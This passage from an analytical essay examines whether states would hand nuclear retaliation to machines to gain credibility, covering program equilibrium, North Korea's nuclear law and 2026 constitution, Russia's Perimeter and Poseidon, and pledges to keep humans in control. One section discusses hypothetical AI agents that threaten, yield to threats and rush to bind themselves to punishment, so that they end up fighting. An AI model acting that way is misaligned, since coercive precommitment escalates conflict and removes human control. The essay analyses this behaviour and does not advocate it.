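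Trachtenberg and Herwig are more convincing here, since leaders who can reverse a decision overnight still control it. The timetables left those leaders very little time, but the leaders still made the decisions. July 1914 is therefore weak evidence that military plans can force unwilling governments into war. Linked automatic systems, however, could do so. If a computer had launched a German attack in response to Russian mobilisation, Bethmann's change of mind and the two monarchs' doubts would have come too late.

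### Programs that read each other

Under some conditions, automatic systems could help rivals cooperate. Suppose A and B must each decide whether to disperse their launchers. Each gets 0 if neither disperses and −10 if both do. If only one disperses, it gets 5 and the other gets −20. Each side is better off dispersing whatever the other does, so both disperse and each loses 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

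*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's text. In this example, each side could submit a program that keeps its launchers in their garrisons if the other program is an exact copy, and disperses them otherwise. If both sides submit this program, both get 0. If one side submits anything else, the other disperses, and the side that deviated gets −10 at best, so neither has a reason to change its program. Each side can therefore commit to cooperating if the other does, without needing to trust it.

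Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others were trying to hurt it. Sharing the island meets that condition. So does B always giving way to A, because −10 is the best B can get against an opponent set on fighting. Reading each other's code therefore does not settle who gets the island. The two states would still have to agree on which program to copy, and each could try to publish the one it prefers first.

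Rival militaries would also struggle to meet the theory's other conditions. Tennenholtz assumes an agreed programming language and a shared computer that runs both programs. The militaries would have to reveal their complete code and prove that it was the code they were running. If one side then fixed a small error in its program, the texts would no longer match and both sides would disperse. Tennenholtz also assumes that a program with faulty syntax hurts only the player who submitted it and benefits everyone else, but a fault in a program that controlled nuclear weapons could kill people in both countries.

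Later designs do not need identical code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies what it does. If that probability is 5 per cent, two such programs simulate each other for about 20 steps on average until one cooperates without running the other. Every earlier step copies that choice, so both sides cooperate.

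Simulating the other side's program would allow for harmless differences in the code, but each military would need a working copy of the other's program and of the data it receives. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs relying on simulation need a shared source of randomness to reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. Rival militaries would then need a random number generator that both trusted.

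### Commitment races

The race to commit first has an informal literature, mostly blog posts about advanced AI. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that judge every action only by its expected consequences. They give in to credible threats and make threats whenever these are likely to work, so each wants to commit itself before it learns what the others have committed to. The order that matters is the one in which they learn about one another, which need not be chronological. The danger is that an agent binds itself before thinking carefully about what it is promising.

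In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define a fair bargain differently. Suppose they are dividing something that could give either of them up to 10 points. The second can have all 10 as long as the first takes no more than 5, but each further point for the first reduces the second's score by 2. One standard formula, the Nash solution, maximizes the product of their scores, which gives the first 5 and the second 10. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same share of its maximum, about 6.7 points. If the first system insists on 6.7 and the second on 10, no division satisfies both, and they fight, each believing it is only resisting a bully.

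Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is big. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent system could avoid the race by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Days later its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from ending in disaster.

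Governments are slower than these imagined agents, and their reputations matter more to them. They also take years to build sensors and launchers, which a rival can often see. But they can switch an existing system to automatic mode in minutes, and the two sides could race to do so first. Requiring both sides to announce the switch a month before it took effect would help, because neither could then bind itself without the other knowing. If both announced, each might still wait for the other to withdraw, but people would be making that choice, and they would know a collision was coming.

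## Do states today seek credibility by handing control to machines?

A commitment race needs at least one government that wants to bind itself. The spread of autonomous weapons does not show that any government wants this, because armed forces automate for many other reasons. Good evidence would have three parts. The government would announce the system, since an adversary must know about it to be deterred by it. The system would leave people with less power to stop the response than they had before. And officials would say that they adopted it to show resolve, for instance by warning an enemy not to count on them hesitating.

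Officials sometimes hide their reasons, so it also helps to check whether a motive other than commitment better explains a weapon's design. The weapon may have to react faster than a person can, keep working after its commanders are dead, finish its task after an enemy has jammed its radio link, or make up for a shortage of soldiers. An owner with any of these aims would usually still want an off switch, but an owner who wanted to be bound would see it as a defect.

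Most automation in conventional forces fails this test. The Phalanx gun can fire without anyone's approval because it has to react quickly, and its crew can turn the automatic mode off. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, expects the United States to need fully autonomous weapons eventually. He argues in ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI* that more automation will bring military dominance. A country could want that advantage in battle without wanting to convince anyone that it can't back down.

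### Reiter's case that states stay flexible

In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that governments resist the temptation to automate nuclear threats for credibility. That temptation should be stronger than for other threats, because nuclear threats are the hardest to believe. But in his view, governments value the freedom to stay out of the wrong wars more than the extra credibility they would gain by giving it up.

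As evidence, he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worded all their alliance treaties so that a signatory could stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. In his reading, the small Western garrisons in Europe, including Berlin's, were not meant as tripwires. He accepts that alliance politics pulled the United States into Vietnam in 1964 and 1965, but considers this an outlier. He also cites the 2025 fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States, when Iran attacked an American base it knew had missile defences and left more vulnerable warships alone.

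The treaties are his best evidence about machines. A government can break a treaty, with some damage to its reputation, but it could not overrule a machine with no off switch. If governments would not accept the weaker constraint, they are unlikely to want the stronger one. The restraint of 2025 is less informative, because governments that wished they had less freedom would also have used the freedom they had.

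Reiter concludes that no state has ever let a computer start a war by itself. Gleditsch, a political scientist, says slightly more cautiously in a short notice of the book that states "rarely" do so. He agrees that scholars should be suspicious of a theory when they can't find clear historical examples of it.

Secrecy weakens this kind of argument, because the record would not include a system hidden as well as Perimeter once was. If a state had secretly switched on an automatic system in 2020, historians might not learn of it until the 2050s.

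Secrecy matters less for credibility than for safety, because a government that built a machine for credibility would have to reveal it to somebody. Reiter's record is therefore strong evidence that no state has openly made such a threat. It is weaker evidence that no state has made one privately, and weaker still that no state has built such a machine.

The record is also short. Nuclear-armed states have had their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If each of those years were an independent trial, the absence of any cases would still be compatible with a chance of up to about 0.6 per cent per year that a given state would automate its retaliation. At that rate, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of today's nine nuclear-armed states would do so within ten years. The years are not independent, because governments tend to keep the policies they have,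 and this makes the past an even poorer guide.

Reiter's finding is compatible with the surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz, in which people were often more willing to give way to an automated threat. The surveys measured how such a threat affects its target, while Reiter studies what leaders will accept for themselves, and few leaders may want to make a threat even if it can work well. Better AI would ease their fear of a malfunction but not their fear of being bound, because a machine that works perfectly binds its owner more tightly than a faulty one does.

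### Who would be most tempted?

Horowitz expects that whether a state automates will depend on how confident it is in its second-strike capability. He expects confident states to keep older procedures, especially for early warning and response, while North Korea, and possibly Pakistan, may feel vulnerable enough to find automation attractive. He has no evidence that either country has automated a launch decision, and he thinks the coming years will show whether his prediction is right.

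McGuire's remarks in ChinaTalk fit the prediction about confident states. He thinks taking people out of the decision would add a lot of risk for very little benefit, because the United States has planned extensively for an attack on its leaders and trusts its forces to carry out a valid order.

Even if Horowitz is right about countries with vulnerable missiles, credibility may not be their motive. A country that expects to lose its missiles in the first few minutes of a war has a reason to launch quickly even if nobody doubts its leader's resolve.

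Horowitz's point that autocrats may automate because they often distrust their own armies is closer to the subject. Some autocrats promote officers for loyalty instead of skill to prevent coups. Such a ruler may fear that soldiers who secretly oppose him would disobey an order to use nuclear weapons, and an algorithm would leave fewer people who could block the launch. Horowitz admits that a ruler who wants to control everything may at first dislike delegating to a machine, but thinks distrust of people could outweigh this.

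A machine of this kind would bind the dictator's officers instead of the dictator. Suppose, as in the basic game, that killing the dictator would be worth 50 to an attacker and that retaliation would leave it with −100. The attacker then holds back only if the chance of retaliation is above one in three. If the dictator's missiles and communications have a 60 per cent chance of surviving, and his officers have a 50 per cent chance of obeying his last orders, the chance of retaliation is 30 per cent and the attacker strikes. Replacing the officers with a machine that worked 95 per cent of the time would raise the chance to 57 per cent, enough to deter the attacker. The dictator would give up little freedom, because the machine would act only after his death.

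McGuire thinks that Russia is the only country with an automated system for nuclear decisions, and that Moscow built it because it does not trust its people to use the weapons. Russia's Perimeter system fits this explanation only in part. It bypassed the crews of the missile silos, as one might expect of a government that distrusted them, but it probably still relied on officers in a bunker. A government determined to rule out disobedience would have removed the officers too. Perhaps Moscow found it easier to trust a few hand-picked officers than many launch crews.

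A ruler who relied on a machine would still have to trust people. Its engineers would know what evidence of his death would trigger it, and plotters who could fake that evidence might be able to set it off, or threaten to.

### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea, an autocracy and a vulnerable nuclear power, has come closer than any other state to announcing automatic retaliation. Its parliament passed a new nuclear law on 8 September 2022. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) explains that the law keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons in Kim Jong Un's hands. The law adds that if an enemy attack endangers his command of the nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance".

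Davenport reads this as a warning that killing Kim would not disable the arsenal. Kim has some reason to fear an attack. South Korea and the United States have simulated a strike on the North Korean leadership in joint exercises. South Korea also has a declared plan, Kill Chain, to destroy North Korean missiles before launch, and a companion plan that targets the leadership.

The clause mentions no computer or sensor. A plan decided in advance could be a computer program or a set of written orders, and most analysts have assumed that people would carry it out. In 2022, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, analysts warned of a catastrophic miscalculation if Kim Jong Un handed launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis. *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* (Kim, 2022), an analysis by Ellen Kim of a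 Washington think tank, is more ambiguous. It describes a commitment to "automation of command and control at lower levels of authority", which could mean machines or officers following fixed orders.

The same law set up a body to help Kim decide when to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), suggests that this body might consider political and economic questions as well as military ones, which sounds more like deliberation than an automatic launch. In APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, the South Korean scholar Jun Bong-geun doubts that the body has much influence while Kim is alive. If he is right, the people who had to act after Kim's death might have little practice in making such decisions.

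Whether it depends on people or software, the trigger is much easier to set off than Kahn's, which required five nuclear explosions. An attack could endanger Kim's command without killing him, and perhaps without being aimed at him. A conventional strike on a communications centre might be enough. Jun warns that the clause makes nuclear use by accident or misunderstanding more likely, especially as the law also requires the forces to be ready to launch under any conditions. Kill Chain adds to the danger because South Korea plans to strike first if it thinks a nuclear attack is imminent, so each side's plan gives the other a reason to act early.

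### What the constitution actually requires

In May 2026 several news organisations reported that North Korea had gone further. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* (2026) stated that a change to the constitution required the military to retaliate with nuclear weapons if a foreign adversary assassinated Kim. It linked the change to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, earlier that year. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* made much the same claim, citing *The Telegraph*.

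The constitution's text does not support them. North Korea's parliament revised the constitution in March 2026, and South Korea's government released a copy in May. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) translates Article 89, which makes Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the commander of the nuclear forces and provides that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation. The article does not mention assassination or require a strike.

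North Korea posted the full constitution on its Naenara website on 10 November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). The Russian news agency Sputnik consulted that version and also describes delegation as something Kim may do. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) lists four major changes, including greater authority for Kim over nuclear forces. An automatic strike is not among them.

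| | What sets it off? | Who acts? | Is a strike mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear law of 2022 | An attack that endangers the command system | Unclear, but they follow a plan decided in advance | Yes |
| Article 89 of the 2026 constitution | Kim's decision to delegate | The nuclear command organisation | No |
| Press reports of May 2026 | A foreign adversary kills Kim | The military | Yes |

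The reports seem to have confused the constitution with the older law. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* quoted the "automatically and immediately" clause in 2022, more than three years before Khamenei was killed, so his death cannot explain the clause. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* shows the confusion, because the article under that headline describes Kim's power to delegate.

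The Institute for the Study of War translates Article 89 as stating that Kim "may" delegate, but writes in its commentary that he "should". If he had to delegate, the article would be close to a standing order. Because it only permits him to, he can wait until a crisis, delegate for a week and take the authority back, or never delegate at all.

*Quick Take* (2026), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, says the article probably changes nothing in practice. It identifies the recipient of the delegated authority as the Nuclear Forces Command, which seems to be subordinate to the commission that Kim chairs, and says plans to delegate his authority had probably existed for years. The Institute for the Study of War, by contrast, considers this the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation. Both may be right, since the 2022 law called for an automatic strike without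 making clear who would order it.

North Korea therefore meets the first part of the test and some of the third. It has published its threat, and it wants enemies to believe that killing Kim would bring retaliation. The Institute for the Study of War mentions this motive and a practical one. North Korea has been spreading its weapons among mobile launchers that may hide in remote areas, and their crews could lose contact with the capital. North Korea does not meet the second part, because Kim's authority would pass to other people and there is no public evidence that it would pass to a machine.

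The threat still has a weakness if people must carry it out. Suppose Kim is dead and his generals must decide whether to follow the plan. South Korea promised an "overwhelming response" to any nuclear attack, so following the plan would probably mean their deaths. They might do better to trade the surviving weapons for amnesty, and Seoul could encourage this by offering amnesty in advance. The problem in the basic game then moves from the ruler to his subordinates.

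A machine would rule out that bargain, which gives Kim a motive to build one. He would not have to change the law, because "automatically" covers a computer as well as a general. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the country has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can make enough material for another 7 to 18 a year. At that rate, it could have between 95 and 190 by mid-2031. A larger arsenal would not remove Kim's motive, even if it made him more confident and less interested in automation, as Horowitz's reasoning suggests it should, because extra warheads are little help if he is dead and no one else can order their use.

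### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that threatens coastal cities, is another candidate. Putin described it publicly in 2018. According to Horowitz, it could in theory lie near an enemy's coast for years, though how close it is to deployment is disputed.

Poseidon, like a ballistic missile, has no crew, but a person may still decide when it attacks. If a waiting torpedo needs an order to attack, a person makes that decision, and the main advantage of hiding it underwater is that an enemy would struggle to destroy it first. If it attacks unless it keeps receiving an order to wait, it retaliates automatically, and a broken radio link could start a nuclear war. Nothing Russia has made public points to the second design. Putin has said that such weapons are meant to get past American missile defences, which concerns Russia's ability to retaliate rather than its willingness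 to do so.

Horowitz suggests that Russia is interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons because it believes its conventional forces are weaker than America's and so relies more on its nuclear ones. The United States chose differently for its new B-21 bomber. In 2016 the general in charge of its bombers and land-based missiles said he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. McGuire writes that Washington has long worried that Russia's Poseidon torpedo might be used by accident.

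Perimeter comes closer to passing the test because it reportedly has an automatic mode and Medvedev has publicly referred to the system. But Russia has not officially said what would trigger it, or that its leaders want to be unable to hold back retaliation.

### Promises to keep people in control

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, the opposite of what a government seeking credibility through machines would announce. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls that when he proposed such a pledge in 2021, Pentagon officials thought it was weird and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks it got into the review almost because they had more important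 things to argue about. If he is right, the Pentagon did not give up a plan for automatic retaliation, because its officials had not seriously considered one.

Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge in 2022. China followed in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi hesitates to call this an agreement, because it consisted of the same sentence in each government's account of the meeting, but he thinks it shows a shared intention.

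| Country | Public position | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for informing and carrying out the president's decision | The Pentagon says that its position has not changed |
| Britain and France | Versions of the American pledge | Horowitz still counts both among the states that have pledged |
| China | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Horowitz still counts it too |
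| Russia | No public pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz | An upgraded Perimeter, possibly with an automatic mode |
| North Korea | An "automatic" strike if an attack endangers Kim's command | The law of 2022, and a published constitution that lets Kim delegate |

The American pledge covers the information a president receives as well as the order, while the Chinese pledge covers only the decision. Neither keeps AI out of nuclear command. McGuire calls the view that they do "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to be very useful in detecting attacks. Congress has also referred to positive human action in carrying out nuclear decisions. Vaddi thinks this wording could apply to a field commander to whom a president had delegated authority, which would make it stricter than the other pledges.

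It is hard to tell how much restraint the pledges show. The United States, Britain and France keep missile submarines at sea and have little need for an automatic trigger, so they lose almost nothing by forgoing one. Horowitz would like more states to agree to keep humans in control of launch decisions, as a way to regulate "dead hand" systems. But he expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike to be less willing to sign, because for them the advantages of an automatic trigger may outweigh the risks.

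Promises to keep humans in control also allow a great deal of delegation. They do not specify which humans, so a dozen generals could hold standing orders to fire if their leader died. If "automatically" in North Korea's law refers to orders of that kind, North Korea could make the same promise as China without changing the law.
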